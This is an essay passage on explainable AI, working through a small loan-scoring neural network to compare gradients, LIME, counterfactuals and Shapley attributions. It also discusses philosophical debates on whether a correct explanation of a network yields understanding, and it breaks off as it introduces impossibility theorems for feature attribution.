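# Why correct explanations of neural networks fail non-experts, and whether explainable AI should aim at understanding

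## One loan refusal and the ways to explain it

Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that tries to explain the outputs of AI systems to people. Most of its work concerns machine learning models, particularly neural networks, because nobody writes their rules by hand. MYCIN, a 1970s medical program that diagnosed blood infections, used rules that people had typed in, so it could list the rules behind a diagnosis. A neural network has no such rules to list. It computes its output through a chain of multiplications and additions, using numbers (the weights) set by a training process. When a lender uses that output to decide on a loan, the applicant will want to know why the network produced it.

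There is usually more than one correct answer to give. A network small enough to work through by hand shows this. It takes two numbers from a loan application, income (x1) and existing debt (x2), both in tens of thousands of pounds, and computes two intermediate values, or hidden units, and a score:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x2 − 1)

s = h1 − 2·h2

The "max" turns any negative result into zero. The bank approves a loan when s is at least 1. An applicant with income 3 and debt 2 gets h1 = 1 and h2 = 1, so s = 1 − 2 = −1 and the bank refuses the loan.

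Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum, and whatever someone offers to explain it the explanans. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) sorts explanations in machine learning by asking separately which part of the system a person wants explained and which part explains it. For the loan, the explanandum is the refusal, or perhaps the score of −1, which is not quite the same thing. Many different things could serve as the explanans.

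### From the full arithmetic to the training data

The three formulas are already a complete explanation. Anyone can put in 3 and 2 and get −1. XAI researchers call how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes its faithfulness, and the formulas are completely faithful. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) remark in *Why Should I Trust You?* that an explanation can seldom be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model. The formulas here also happen to be readable, because the network is very small and h1 looks like the income left over after debt and h2 like the debt above a tolerated £10,000.

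A shorter explanation is the gradient, which measures how fast the score changes when one input moves slightly and the other stays fixed. Around this applicant both hidden units are above zero, so the formulas simplify to s = x1 − 3·x2 + 2. The gradient is therefore +1 for income and −3 for debt, which means an extra thousand pounds of debt lowers the score three times as much as an extra thousand of income raises it.

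This holds only near the applicant. For somebody with income 1 and debt 2, h1 stays at zero when income changes slightly, so the gradient for income is 0, even though an income of 5 would get that person the loan. Sarpong and Commey (2026) call this problem saturation in their survey of explanation methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. In their example, moving a feature from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, but the gradient at 1 is only 0.034, which makes the feature look almost irrelevant.

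Most models have formulas that nobody can simplify by hand, so people fit a surrogate model instead. The best-known method is LIME, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues. LIME generates many variants of the input, runs the model on each, gives the most weight to the variants closest to the original, and fits a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few features. The fit balances the surrogate's mismatch with the model in that neighbourhood against the surrogate's complexity. Fitted to close variants of the refused applicant, a weighted sum would recover x1 − 3·x2 + 2 exactly. If the variants include debts below 1, the fit shifts, because there the network computes x1 − x2. With income 3 and no debt, for example, the network's score is 3, but the close-range formula gives 5. A LIME explanation therefore depends on how wide a neighbourhood LIME uses around the applicant, and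 readers are rarely told the width.

Counterfactual explanations leave the inside of the model alone. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed them for automated decisions, and their example is also a loan: the bank refused because the applicant's income was £30,000, and at £45,000 it would have said yes. In general form, such an explanation gives the values that led to a score and other values that, with everything else constant, would have led to a different score. The small network yields two obvious ones:

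- With the same income, a debt of at most 4/3 (about £13,300) would have been enough.
- With the same debt, an income of at least 5 (£50,000) would have been enough.

Changing both also works, for example to income 4 and debt 5/3. Wachter and colleagues' ideal is the counterfactual that changes as little as possible, but which one that is depends on how change is measured. If the changes in income and debt are added up, the smallest is paying off two thirds of a unit of debt. By straight-line distance, the nearest approvable applicant has income 3.2 and debt 1.4. Neither measure takes into account whether this particular person could more easily earn more or owe less, so Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several counterfactuals to choose from. They want explanations to help a person understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time, and they argue that none of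 this requires knowing the model's internal logic.

The debt counterfactual easily becomes the rule "approve if debt is at most 4/3". This rule is correct for every applicant with income 3. But it would refuse an applicant with income 6 and debt 2, who scores 4 − 2 = 2 and gets the loan. XAI researchers call an explanation local if it concerns a single prediction and global if it concerns the whole model. The rule does not look local, so it can mislead. If the bank's letter said that it lends to people with debts under £13,300, this would be correct for the applicant's own case but would give them a false idea of how the bank decides.

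Finally, one could explain the refusal by describing where the network's numbers came from. Suppose the bank trained the network on its past loans, using a training objective (the quantity that training tries to improve) that rewarded high scores for loans that borrowers had repaid and low scores for loans they had not. The explanation would then be that earlier borrowers with debts like this one often failed to repay, so training pushed the weight on h2 down to −2.

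With this account, the applicant can raise objections that the other explanations don't allow. The records might be twenty years old, or come from a different town. Räz makes a related point about counterfactuals. Asking which other inputs would have changed the result takes the model for granted, when it might be more appropriate to ask whether the bank should use a different model.

Surrogates and counterfactuals are post hoc explanations: a separate method produces them after training, whereas anyone can read the arithmetic off this simple network. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, are wary of post hoc methods because many use only the model's outputs, so their explanations can be artefacts of the method. With the loan network, one can at least check the explanations against three lines of arithmetic.

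### Sharing out the score between income and debt

Applicants often get a different sort of explanation, a list of the factors that counted for and against them. XAI researchers call this a feature attribution. It gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to a prediction. These scores would be easy to assign for a plain weighted sum, but in the loan network the effect of income depends on the debt. If the debt is zero, raising income from 0 to 3 adds 3 points. If the debt is 2, the same rise adds only 1 point, because the first two units of income bring x1 − x2 up to zero. It is therefore unclear whether income should score 3 points or 1.

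The usual way out comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the gains of a joint venture among the players who take part in it. Let the players arrive one at a time, credit each with the change that their arrival makes, and average over every possible order of arrival. To explain a model, as Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, set out, one treats the features as the players and the model's output as the gains. One detail needs settling first. A model cannot run with a missing input, so a feature that has not yet "arrived" must have some stand-in value. In the version that Sundararajan and Najmi favour, the stand-ins come from a single reference input, the baseline. With two features and a baseline (b1, b2), income's share of the applicant's score is

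½·[s(3, b2) − s(b1, b2)] + ½·[s(3, 2) − s(b1, 2)]

and the share of debt follows in the same way.

The baseline is a person with no income and no debt, (0, 0), whose score is 0. If income is added first, the score rises from 0 to 3, a change of +3, and adding debt then lowers it from 3 to −1, a change of −4. If debt is added first, the score falls from 0 to −2, a change of −2, and adding income then raises it to −1, a change of +1. Averaged over the two orders, the change is +2 for income and −3 for debt. These add up to −1, the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline score.

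Now suppose the baseline is an applicant whom the bank approved, with income 4, debt 1 and a score of 3. Reducing income from 4 to 3 lowers the score by one point, and raising debt from 1 to 2 lowers it by three, whichever change is made first. Income therefore contributes −1 and debt −3, which add up to the gap of −4.

Income's attribution has changed sign, though the application and the network are the same and both calculations are correct. The applicant's income of 3 counts for them in the comparison with the penniless stranger, who has none, and against them in the comparison with the approved applicant, whose income is 4. Sarpong and Commey write that "different baselines answer different questions", and they object only when researchers conceal their baseline or present the result as the one true attribution. That is reasonable advice for researchers, but it does little for an applicant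 who receives a bar chart labelled "income: +2" with no baseline given.

According to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, a 2026 audit of Shapley methods, tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point, and the choice between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally change the attribution. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) adds that zero can mean different things in two equivalent models that code their features differently. If the bank recorded income as the distance from the national average, "zero income" would describe an average earner. Another problem with (0, 0) in the loan example is that the bank would refuse this person too, so the comparison explains why the applicant did worse than another refused person.

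For credit decisions, it seems more natural to compare the applicant with somebody who got the loan. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, written at the US bank Wells Fargo, do this with the same two-feature formula. But there are many approved applicants. The bank could use an approved point with very good values on everything, one with median values, the nearest point at which the decision flips (a counterfactual again), or the nearest point the applicant could reach by changing just one thing. Nair and colleagues leave the choice to the user of the method, and US regulation leaves it open as well. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on notices of refusal, lets lenders that use credit scores pick their reasons by comparing the applicant with people who barely passed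 or with all applicants.

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, tested how much the choice of comparison group affects the explanation. They simulated a large population of borrowers and trained a credit model on it (an ensemble of decision trees, not a neural network). They then used Shapley attribution to explain refusals by comparing refused applicants with people who had only just passed. One comparison group was drawn at random from those people, and the other contained the ones the model treated as most similar to the refused applicant. Switching from the random group to the similar one changed the leading reason for 32 percent of refused applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula behind the simulation, while keeping the same comparison group, changed it for only about 7 percent.

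One of their applicants had a recent serious late payment and was using 53 percent of the available credit. Compared with the random set, late payments added 1.87 to the applicant's excess risk and credit use subtracted 0.07, in units of log odds (a logarithmic scale for the chance of default). Compared with the similar set, whose members all had late payments too, late payments added 0.61 and credit use added 1.14. Changing the comparison set therefore changed the main reason for refusal from paying late to borrowing too much. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was unusually large, but the 32 percent covers all the refused applicants they sampled.

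An attribution depends on which output is being explained as well as on the baseline. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) compares attributions for a model's score, its probability and its yes-or-no decision, and finds that they can disagree about which feature is most important and even about the signs. The loan network shows a mild form of this. Suppose an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, and the baseline is again the approved applicant (4, 1). The bank approves both incomes at a debt of 1 and refuses both at a debt of 2. Income therefore gets 0 and debt gets −1, even though the lower income explains part of the score.

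A third choice is how to take a feature away. SHAP, the best-known family of Shapley methods, began with a proposal by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee to replace the single baseline with an average over people in the data. In one version, the average includes only people who share the feature values already in place. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this version can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. Their example model takes two inputs, x and y, and computes y² without using x. One rare person in the data has x = 5 and y = 5, while everybody else has x = 1 and a y of 1 or 2. For the rare person's output of 25, the method gives x and y equal credit, about 11.25 each, because x = 5 is enough to identify that person. If the law forbade lenders to use x, an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model was using it.

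### Different questions, different levels and rival answers

These differences have more than one cause, but much of the variety comes from people asking different questions. "Why did I score lower than the person you approved?" and "Why did I score lower than someone with nothing?" have different answers because they compare the applicant with different people. The sign flip for income and the difference between the score and the decision also come from asking different questions. Räz lists a series of questions that a single refused applicant might have, including which input the bank used and which model it ran. The answers don't conflict, but they cause confusion when they are all labelled "the contribution of income".

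Explanations also differ in their level. One could explain the refusal by the voltages in the bank's computer, by the network's weights, by the two input features, or by the training that produced the weights. *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (Yao, 2021) starts from three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr used for the visual system: the task, the procedure that carries it out, and the physical machinery. It adds a social level, the role that a model plays among people. In the loan case, this would cover whether a bank should base the decision on a score at all. Yao holds that lower levels do not replace higher ones, since no one needs to follow the electrons in a processor to explain what a program does. An explanation should use the level at which somebody could intervene, for example an applicant by changing a debt or a bank by changing its training data.

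The remaining explanations address the same question at the same level and still differ. Integrated gradients, another attribution method, also needs a baseline. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the applicant, changing all the features together instead of adding them one at a time, and adds up the gradients along the way. The gradient for income is +1 all the way from (0, 0) to (3, 2), for a total of +3. The gradient for debt is −1 over the first half of the line, where h2 is still zero, and −3 over the second half, for a total of −4.

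| What is explained | Compared with | Method | Income | Debt | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | no income, no debt (0, 0) | Shapley | +2 | −3 | −1 |
| Score | no income, no debt (0, 0) | Integrated gradients | +3 | −4 | −1 |
| Score | approved applicant (4, 1) | Shapley | −1 | −3 | −4 |
| Score | approved applicant (4, 1) | Integrated gradients | −1 | −3 | −4 |
| Decision | approved applicant (4, 1) | Shapley | 0 | −1 | −1 |

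The methods agree when the applicant is compared with the approved applicant, because the score is a simple weighted sum between those two people. They disagree when the comparison is with (0, 0), and asking the question more carefully does not help, because the question was already the same for each method. Shapley proved that his division is the only one with certain desirable properties, such as that the shares add up to the total and that a player who changes nothing gets nothing. But the proof applies only once somebody has defined the game. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that there are many ways to turn a model into a game, with very different results, and they conclude that the uniqueness result loses its meaning. There can still be good reasons to prefer one method, but they have to come from outside the network.

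The weights also allow rival explanations. If we double the weights into h1, so that it becomes max(0, 2·x1 − 2·x2), and halve its weight in the score from 1 to ½, every applicant gets exactly the same score as before. But someone who judges the hidden units by their output weights would say that h2 matters twice as much as h1 in the original network and four times as much in the new one. The bank can look up which version it has on file, but no method that uses only the scores can tell them apart. Sarpong and Commey list, as a desirable property of an attribution method, that it should give identical results for models that compute the same function. Rescaling the weights doesn't change the results of a method with this property, but those results cannot show which of the two networks is running.

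### When the network has billions of weights

The loan network has six numbers and a threshold, but large networks have billions of weights, and at one weight per second a person would need more than thirty years to read out the first billion. The full arithmetic is still available and faithful, but it is no use to a human reader because, as Schuster and Boge note, people cannot keep so many parameters in mind while retracing a calculation. They describe the consequence as a trade-off in which an explanation has to leave out more to be easier to grasp. In their view, how much to leave out depends on the reader, so a researcher looking for a bug needs more detail than a user deciding whether to trust one prediction.

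Larger networks are also harder to explain because their hidden units no longer have a convenient reading such as "income left over after debt", and their inputs may be pixels or fragments of words, which mean little individually. LIME avoids relying on individual pixels by describing an image as larger patches that are either present or absent, but this limits what it can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No list of patches could explain that label, because the tone covers the whole image.

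Exact Shapley attribution needed four runs of the loan network for each baseline. With thirty features it would need over a billion, so practical tools estimate the values from samples. A large network of these hidden units also has infinitely many versions that behave identically, because the doubling and halving trick works on any such unit with any positive factor.

Wrong explanations also become much harder to catch. A single counterexample with income 6 was enough to refute the rule about debts under 4/3. Schuster and Boge point out that for a large network there is typically no definitive standard to check an explanation against. People may then judge an explanation by whether it looks sensible, which doesn't show that it is faithful to the model. Sarpong and Commey warn that a heat map of an image can highlight the object a person would have pointed to while the model relies on something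 outside it.

The counterfactual is almost the only explanation in the collection that need not get longer as the network grows. "With a debt of £13,300 you would have got the loan" takes one line whether the network has six weights or six billion. But an applicant can know that this line is true and still have no idea what the bank would decide for the neighbour, who has income 6 and debt 2. The same goes for "income +2, debt −3". The refusal is explainable, in the sense used here, if a correct explanation of it exists. That doesn't guarantee that the applicant understands it, which means grasping why it happened and would show in, for example, a good prediction about the neighbour. Why do correct explanations of neural networks so often fail to help people without training in machine learning understand what the network did? And should explainable AI aim at understanding instead, with explanation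 as one means to it?

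## Whether every correct account of a network is an explanation

The loan network's three formulas are correct, complete and short. The equivalent document for a large network would also be correct and complete, but nobody could follow it. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that it would still be an explanation. They dispute the common belief that, because accuracy requires complexity, AI systems become less explainable as they become more accurate. In their view, people who believe this confuse explainability with understanding, and complexity harms only understanding.

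To show this, they apply each of four well-known accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science to a medical network, and argue that none of them limits how large an explanation can be.

### Four accounts and one mammogram

Researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital built a network that grades breast density, which matters because dense tissue is a risk factor for breast cancer. They based it on ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network with 18 layers, then trained it on 41,479 mammograms and tested it on 8,977. It gives each image one of four grades, from fatty to dense. In testing, its grades matched expert assessments 77 percent of the time, or 87 percent when the only options were dense and not dense. In clinical use, the figures were 90 and 94 percent.

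On the deductive-nomological account, which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set out in 1948, explaining an event means deducing it from true premises that include at least one law. For example, we can explain why a steel bearing moves across a table by citing the law that magnetic fields attract ferrous metals and the fact that somebody has brought a magnet close. Now suppose the network grades a patient's mammogram as dense. The law-like premises are the network's architecture, all of its weights, and the rule that it chooses the most probable grade. The particular facts are the pixel values, and the grade follows by arithmetic. The loan refusal fits the same pattern, because the three formulas, an income of 3 and a debt of 2 together imply a score of −1.

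Hempel added the inductive-statistical account for events that laws make probable but not certain. A mutated BRCA1 gene raises the probability of breast cancer, so it can help explain why a patient has the disease. Erasmus and colleagues use this account to explain the network's accuracy rather than the patient's grade. They treat the training procedure as the statistical law and the training images as the facts.

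Wesley Salmon's causal-mechanical account holds that we explain an event by citing the causal processes and interactions that led to it. For example, noise-cancelling headphones work because one sound wave meets another with the opposite phase. In the network, the causal processes are the input of the image and the operations of each layer, and the interactions are the signals that pass between nodes.

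The new mechanists, a more recent group of philosophers, explain a phenomenon by identifying parts, saying what each part does, and showing how the parts together regularly produce the phenomenon. A textbook diagram of protein synthesis does this. In a neural network, the parts are nodes and layers, and their activity is signalling. The explanation could continue down to the computer's circuits, but Erasmus and colleagues stop at the nodes because nothing suggests that the grade depends on details of the hardware.

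### Why complexity might not matter

Erasmus and colleagues' central claim, which they call the indefeasibility thesis, is that making an explanation more complicated doesn't make the thing it explains any less explainable. The argument is simplest for deduction. If a result follows from a law and some facts, and we replace the law with a hundred smaller laws that jointly imply it, the result still follows. They argue the same for explanations that list more causes or parts.

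Erasmus and colleagues hold that an explanation with irrelevant premises is still an explanation. A standard example in philosophy is "hexed" salt, which somebody has cast a spell on. All hexed salt dissolves in water, so one can deduce that this hexed salt will dissolve. They accept that mentioning the spell makes the explanation much worse, but they still count it as one.

The thesis is weaker for statistical explanations. They write that the BRCA1 mutation could not explain a patient's cancer if it made cancer less likely. Yet they also maintain that an event is no less explainable when further statistical facts leave it with a low probability, as they allow may happen. These two claims are hard to reconcile, but the conflict does little to weaken their main case. A trained network with fixed weights gives the same output for the same input, so explaining a single grade doesn't require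 probabilities.

Understanding, unlike explanation, depends on the person. Drawing on recent philosophy of science, Erasmus and colleagues say that to understand something, a person must have an explanation of it and stand in some suitable relation to that explanation. Philosophers disagree about what this relation is. Henk de Regt, for example, asks whether a scientist can recognise a theory's characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. An engineer might be able to do this for the density network when a radiologist could not. People can therefore explain things they do not understand.

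### Turning one explanation into another

If explanations already exist and people can't follow them, what remains is to turn them into explanations that are easier to understand. Erasmus and colleagues call this interpretation. They call a network interpretable if somebody can do this for it, and they sort interpretations in three ways.

An interpretation is partial if it still explains the same thing, for example by replacing a long deduction with a shorter one. It is total if it changes every part of the explanation, including what is explained. Suppose an explanation says that a variable v matters for grading breast tissue, and v turns out to measure tissue that looks white on the scan. Replacing v with "white tissue" throughout gives a total interpretation.

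An interpretation is local if it explains only some of the cases that the original explained. For example, a network might learn to output the absolute value of its input, so −1 and 1 both give 1. The full explanation uses the function h(x) = |x|. For positive inputs alone, f(x) = x is enough, but it doesn't explain the output for −1, so it is local relative to the full explanation. The loan network's close-range formula, x1 − 3·x2 + 2, is likewise local relative to the three original formulas. It is exactly right for applicants whose income exceeds their debt and whose debt exceeds £10,000. Someone who forgot that f applies only to positive inputs would predict −1 for an input of −1, which is the same mistake as reading a rule about one applicant's debt as the bank's general policy.

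Finally, an interpretation can be approximative or isomorphic. An approximative one replaces the network with a simpler function whose outputs are close to the network's, as LIME does around a single input. Another method, distillation, trains a decision tree to reproduce the network's outputs on many inputs. A large enough tree can match the network as closely as one likes, but trees distilled from useful networks tend to be very large. A tree that matches the network nearly perfectly is no simpler than the network, and its only possible advantage is that people may find trees more familiar. Such a tree is close to an isomorphic interpretation, which keeps the network's whole structure and changes only its form. Changing the form may or may not help, just as a person can understand a sentence in English but not its exact translation.

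This theory makes sense of much that XAI researchers do, but they can't use it to judge whether they have succeeded. Erasmus and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can assess an interpretation without first deciding what makes an explanation understandable, and they leave that decision to others.

### Whether anyone can give a true account

In *Axe the X in XAI*, the philosopher Andrés Páez rejects the argument almost entirely. He says the indefeasibility thesis is either trivial or false. If "explanation" means the causes themselves, whether or not anybody knows them, then every output has one. If it means a true description that somebody could give, he thinks there often isn't one for deep networks. Erasmus and colleagues had already rejected the trivial reading by saying they mean the explanations scientists actually give, so the disagreement is about whether anyone can give a true explanation.

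The first of Páez's two reasons for doubt is that nobody can make sense of how the weights relate to the input features, because the effect of each input depends on all the others. But the effect of income also depends on debt in the loan network, and the formulas still imply the refusal. For a large network, this interdependence is a good reason to expect that people won't understand the explanation, as Erasmus and colleagues accept.

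The other reason is that nobody can check the weights. A deep network usually has a huge number of weight settings that predict about equally well, and no amount of training data would rule out all but one. Machine learning researchers call such a model non-identifiable. Páez concludes that we can't verify which of the equivalent models produced an output, so the true description exists but is "forever inaccessible to human subjects".

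This doesn't follow, because identifiability concerns whether one could work out the weights from data, and the hospital has no need to do that. Training produced one particular set of weights, stored in a file the developers can open. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, list the learned connection weights among the things developers know exhaustively. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, say that researchers know a network's weights exactly and can intervene on it at any point, but still do not understand it. The small loan network isn't identifiable either, because doubling some weights and halving others leaves every score unchanged. If being unidentifiable made a network unexplainable, a network with six weights would be as unexplainable as one with six billion.

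The objection is stronger for outsiders such as applicants and auditors, who see only the scores. They cannot give a true account of the loan network's weights unless the bank discloses them.

Both sides agree that an explanation has to be true, a requirement philosophers call factivity. Páez uses this requirement against simplified models. He quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who points out that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model and make the original unnecessary. A simplified model must therefore be wrong somewhere. This is a problem for Erasmus and colleagues, because an approximative interpretation is supposed to produce another explanation, and by their own standard a false explanation would not count.

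Rudin's point is too strong for local explanations, since the close-range loan formula is simpler than the network and exactly right in its region. An approximation can also be part of a true explanation if there is a known limit on its error. Suppose a simplified model gives the refused applicant a score of −0.8, with a proven error of at most 0.5 for this applicant. The real score is then no higher than −0.3, and the refusal follows from true premises. LIME has no such guarantee, since a good fit to its sample of variants doesn't limit the error in any one case.

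If explanations did not have to be true, some very poor ones would qualify. Grimsley, in *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence*, discusses a system by Harrison and colleagues in which one AI plays the video game Frogger and a second AI gives reasons for its moves. The researchers interrupted human players during the game, asked them to explain a recent move, and trained the second AI on their answers. It produces sensible reasons that a human might have had in the same situation, but these need not have anything to do with what happened inside the AI that was playing. Grimsley does not count them as explanations, and adds that the second AI is also a black box that needs explaining.

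### Laws, causes and mechanisms

Páez also denies that a network's weights are laws. Hempel required laws to be general and excluded any statement equivalent to a finite list of particular facts. Páez says that a description of a trained network is such a list, with one fact for each weight, and that it concerns an artefact made for a single purpose. Schuster and Boge, replying to the same argument in 2025, are also sceptical that a network instantiates a law.

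He is right about the list, but the function that the weights define is more general. The loan formulas cover applications that nobody has submitted, and they imply what the score would have been with a smaller debt. But they apply only to this one network. Erasmus and colleagues' example of a local law, an "Earthly Law of Gravitation", also mentions one particular object, but it follows from a law that holds everywhere. The loan formulas hold because the bank installed these weights, and they would stop holding if the bank retrained the network. "Rule" seems a better word for them than "law", so the mammogram explanation doesn't quite meet Hempel's standard.

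Deduction has an older problem, which Schuster and Boge illustrate with the usual example of a flagpole. One can deduce the length of the shadow from the pole's height and the angle of the sun. One can also deduce the height from the shadow and the angle, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. The loan network has the same problem. Given a score of −1 and a debt of 2, the formulas imply that the applicant's income is 3, or £30,000. The premises are true and the deduction is valid, but the score doesn't explain why the applicant earns that much. So a correct deduction from a correct description of the network isn't always an explanation.

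Requiring an explanation to cite causes would exclude the backwards deduction, but Páez objects that networks have no causes in Salmon's sense. Salmon's causal processes are physical, such as a transfer of energy, whereas a network passes numbers around, so talk of neurons and signals is only an analogy. The hardware contains physical causes, but each run may use different components, and Páez sees no way to match them to the network's calculations.

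That is a reasonable objection to using Salmon's account, but James Woodward offers another, which defines causes in terms of interventions. One thing causes another if changing it, and nothing else that matters, would change the other. If a programmer forces h2 to zero for the refused applicant and leaves h1 at 1, the score goes from −1 to 1 and the bank approves the loan. In this sense h2 is a cause of the refusal. The score isn't a cause of the income, since editing the score wouldn't change what the applicant earns. Páez himself says a theory like Woodward's would have been a more natural choice for networks. Erasmus and colleagues avoided it because Woodward also wants explanations to be deeper or more satisfying, and they don't think such qualities should decide whether something is explainable.

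Grimsley denies that even Woodward's account can work for deep networks. He argues that the nodes are so interconnected that nobody can change one without disturbing the rest, and that complexity therefore does prevent causal explanation. Kästner and Crook argue instead that researchers can perform any conceivable experiment on a network and see all of its consequences. Their argument is stronger, because software can overwrite the value of one node and hold fixed whichever others the experimenter chooses. But a person would have to take in millions of results, which is again a problem of understanding.

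Kästner and Crook believe that researchers can reduce those results to something people can follow. They defend mechanistic interpretability, which studies what the parts of a trained network do and how they work together, much as biologists study an organism. Their main example is work by Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, an image classifier. Olah's team found a circuit that detects curves. A circuit is a part of a network that carries out a particular behaviour, and this one has about 50,000 parameters and spans five early layers.

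To find it, the team generated images that strongly activated each neuron, grouped the neurons by what they responded to, and traced their connections back to the input. The network combined simple filters to detect short lines, and combined those lines to detect curves. To check whether the neurons might only be recognising a few familiar curved objects, the team tested them with artificial images, and found that they responded to curves whatever the colour or fill. One researcher then set the weights of a new circuit by hand, following the team's description of how the original worked, and the new circuit's responses were very similar to the original's.

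Páez writes that in a network "there is no genuine mechanism to speak of". That is hard to maintain after this experiment, because the description was good enough to build a working replacement. The description does not explain why InceptionV1 gives a particular photograph a particular label, since curve detection is only an early step. Still, this kind of knowledge can explain otherwise puzzling failures. Kästner and Crook mention CLIP, a model that matches images with text, which classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Highlighting the label as important for the output would not have explained why the model relied on it.

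### Explaining the network or repeating it

If a few sentences explain what the 50,000 weights in the curve circuit do, the weights themselves may explain nothing and may only be the computation written down. Grimsley similarly argues that a scientific model can explain something outside itself, but that it isn't clear how a model could explain itself.

Whether this objection succeeds depends on what is being explained. If a patient wants to know why the network graded one mammogram as dense, the weights and pixel values imply that grade without containing it. (Erasmus and colleagues include the output value among their premises, which looks circular, but the deduction doesn't need it.) If a researcher wants to know why the network grades mammograms the way it does in general, the weights define that behaviour, so listing them only restates what needs explaining. Páez notes that the four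 accounts cover explanations of individual events, not of whole models.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish explaining observations from repeating them by connecting understanding with compression. Drawing on Daniel Wilkenfeld, they say that someone understands a set of observations if they have a shorter description from which they could reproduce the observations or predict new ones. The companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), likewise says that good explanations use regularities in observations to compress them. Compression alone isn't enough, since zipping a document doesn't help anyone understand it.

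By this standard, the three loan formulas explain something, because they replace an endless table of applicants and scores. The weights of ResNet-18, about 11 million numbers in the standard version, are also far shorter than a table of every possible mammogram with its grade. But the weights don't compress the network itself, whereas the account of the curve circuit greatly compresses part of InceptionV1.

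Ayonrinde and Jaburi also ask for more than matching outputs. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if its outputs match the network's, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match too. A simplified credit model that correctly predicts the refusal from the applicant's postcode might be behaviourally faithful, but it would not be explanatorily faithful, because the loan network never uses a postcode.

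If explaining is compressing, a longer explanation of the same behaviour explains less, so complexity counts against explanation. Philip Kitcher's unificationist account, which Erasmus and colleagues had left out, raises the same difficulty. Kitcher holds that science explains by deriving many phenomena from a few patterns of argument, whereas a description of one network's weights adds many premises and covers only that network's outputs. In *Interpretability and Unification*, Erasmus and Brunet (2022) concede that such a description can make a body of explanations less unified, but hold that a derivation from a less unified body is still an explanation, though not as good a one. They add that unification is a property of theories, not of single explanations, and that AI research has some of it because one training method or architecture serves many tasks.

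The distinction between an explanation and a good explanation protects the thesis from almost any counterexample. Whenever someone offers an account on which complexity matters, Erasmus and Brunet can reply that complexity affects only the quality of an explanation. But this makes the thesis not very informative, because most people who call a network unexplainable are complaining about the quality of the explanations. Recent papers still raise this complaint, even about networks whose weights are available. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes neural networks as structurally transparent although their inner workings elude understanding, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls interpreting networks with billions of parameters an unsolved problem.

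### Explanations as answers to questions

Some philosophers, who hold pragmatic accounts of explanation, would say that a list of weights isn't an explanation until it answers somebody's question. Bas van Fraassen, whom Schuster and Boge quote, called explanation "a three-term relation between theory, fact, and context". The context includes the alternative the questioner has in mind. Peter Achinstein analysed explaining as something a speaker does to make a matter understandable to an audience.

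In the mammogram case, the patient may ask why the network graded her tissue as dense rather than the next grade down. Her radiologist may ask why it graded this year's image as dense but not last year's. A developer may ask why the network's grade differed from the radiologist's. All three would get the same list of weights. The weights and the images together imply answers to the first two questions, but the list doesn't identify the difference that the patient or the radiologist asked about. The weights and images aren't enough to answer the developer's question, because the answer also depends on how the radiologist judged the image.

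Erasmus and colleagues anticipate this objection. They say one can allow for context by choosing whichever of the four accounts suits the purpose, and that pragmatists only add conditions to a structure everyone accepts. They also argue that, since understanding requires an explanation, a person's failure to understand doesn't show that there is no explanation. This last argument is sound, but it works only against the view that an explanation must produce understanding. A pragmatist can make the weaker claim that an explanation must address the question asked. If an applicant asks why the bank approved someone else, an accurate comparison of the applicant with a person who has no income and no debt answers a different question, however well the applicant understands it.

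More recent work leans towards the pragmatists without giving up truth. Kästner and Crook count any information that removes a system's opacity as an explanation, and opacity depends on a person's interests and what they already know. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that the best explanation depends on the recipient's concepts and purposes, but that its faithfulness depends on the network. Schuster and Boge think that different types of explanation can suit the same phenomenon, depending on the context.

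These views have different consequences for a hospital that has promised its patients an explanation. If Erasmus and colleagues are right, the hospital could keep its promise by giving a patient the network's 11 million weights and a page of pixel values, and if she wanted more, she would have to ask for an interpretation. A pragmatist would say the hospital had not yet explained anything to her. Páez would prefer the hospital to promise understanding, which is why he proposes renaming the field "understandable AI".

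## Proofs and experiments on how many explanations fit one network

A bank that does not want to send applicants its network's weights can send a shorter explanation, and feature attributions are a popular choice. In the loan network, income's attribution changed sign with the baseline. Even if the bank's letter names the baseline and the method, a reader may still be unable to tell how the model behaves, as Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*.

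### One attribution and two lenders

Their theorem concerns a person who sees only an attribution and uses it to answer a question about the model, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise an applicant's score. It covers attribution methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline score, and linear if its attribution for a sum of two models is the sum of their attributions.

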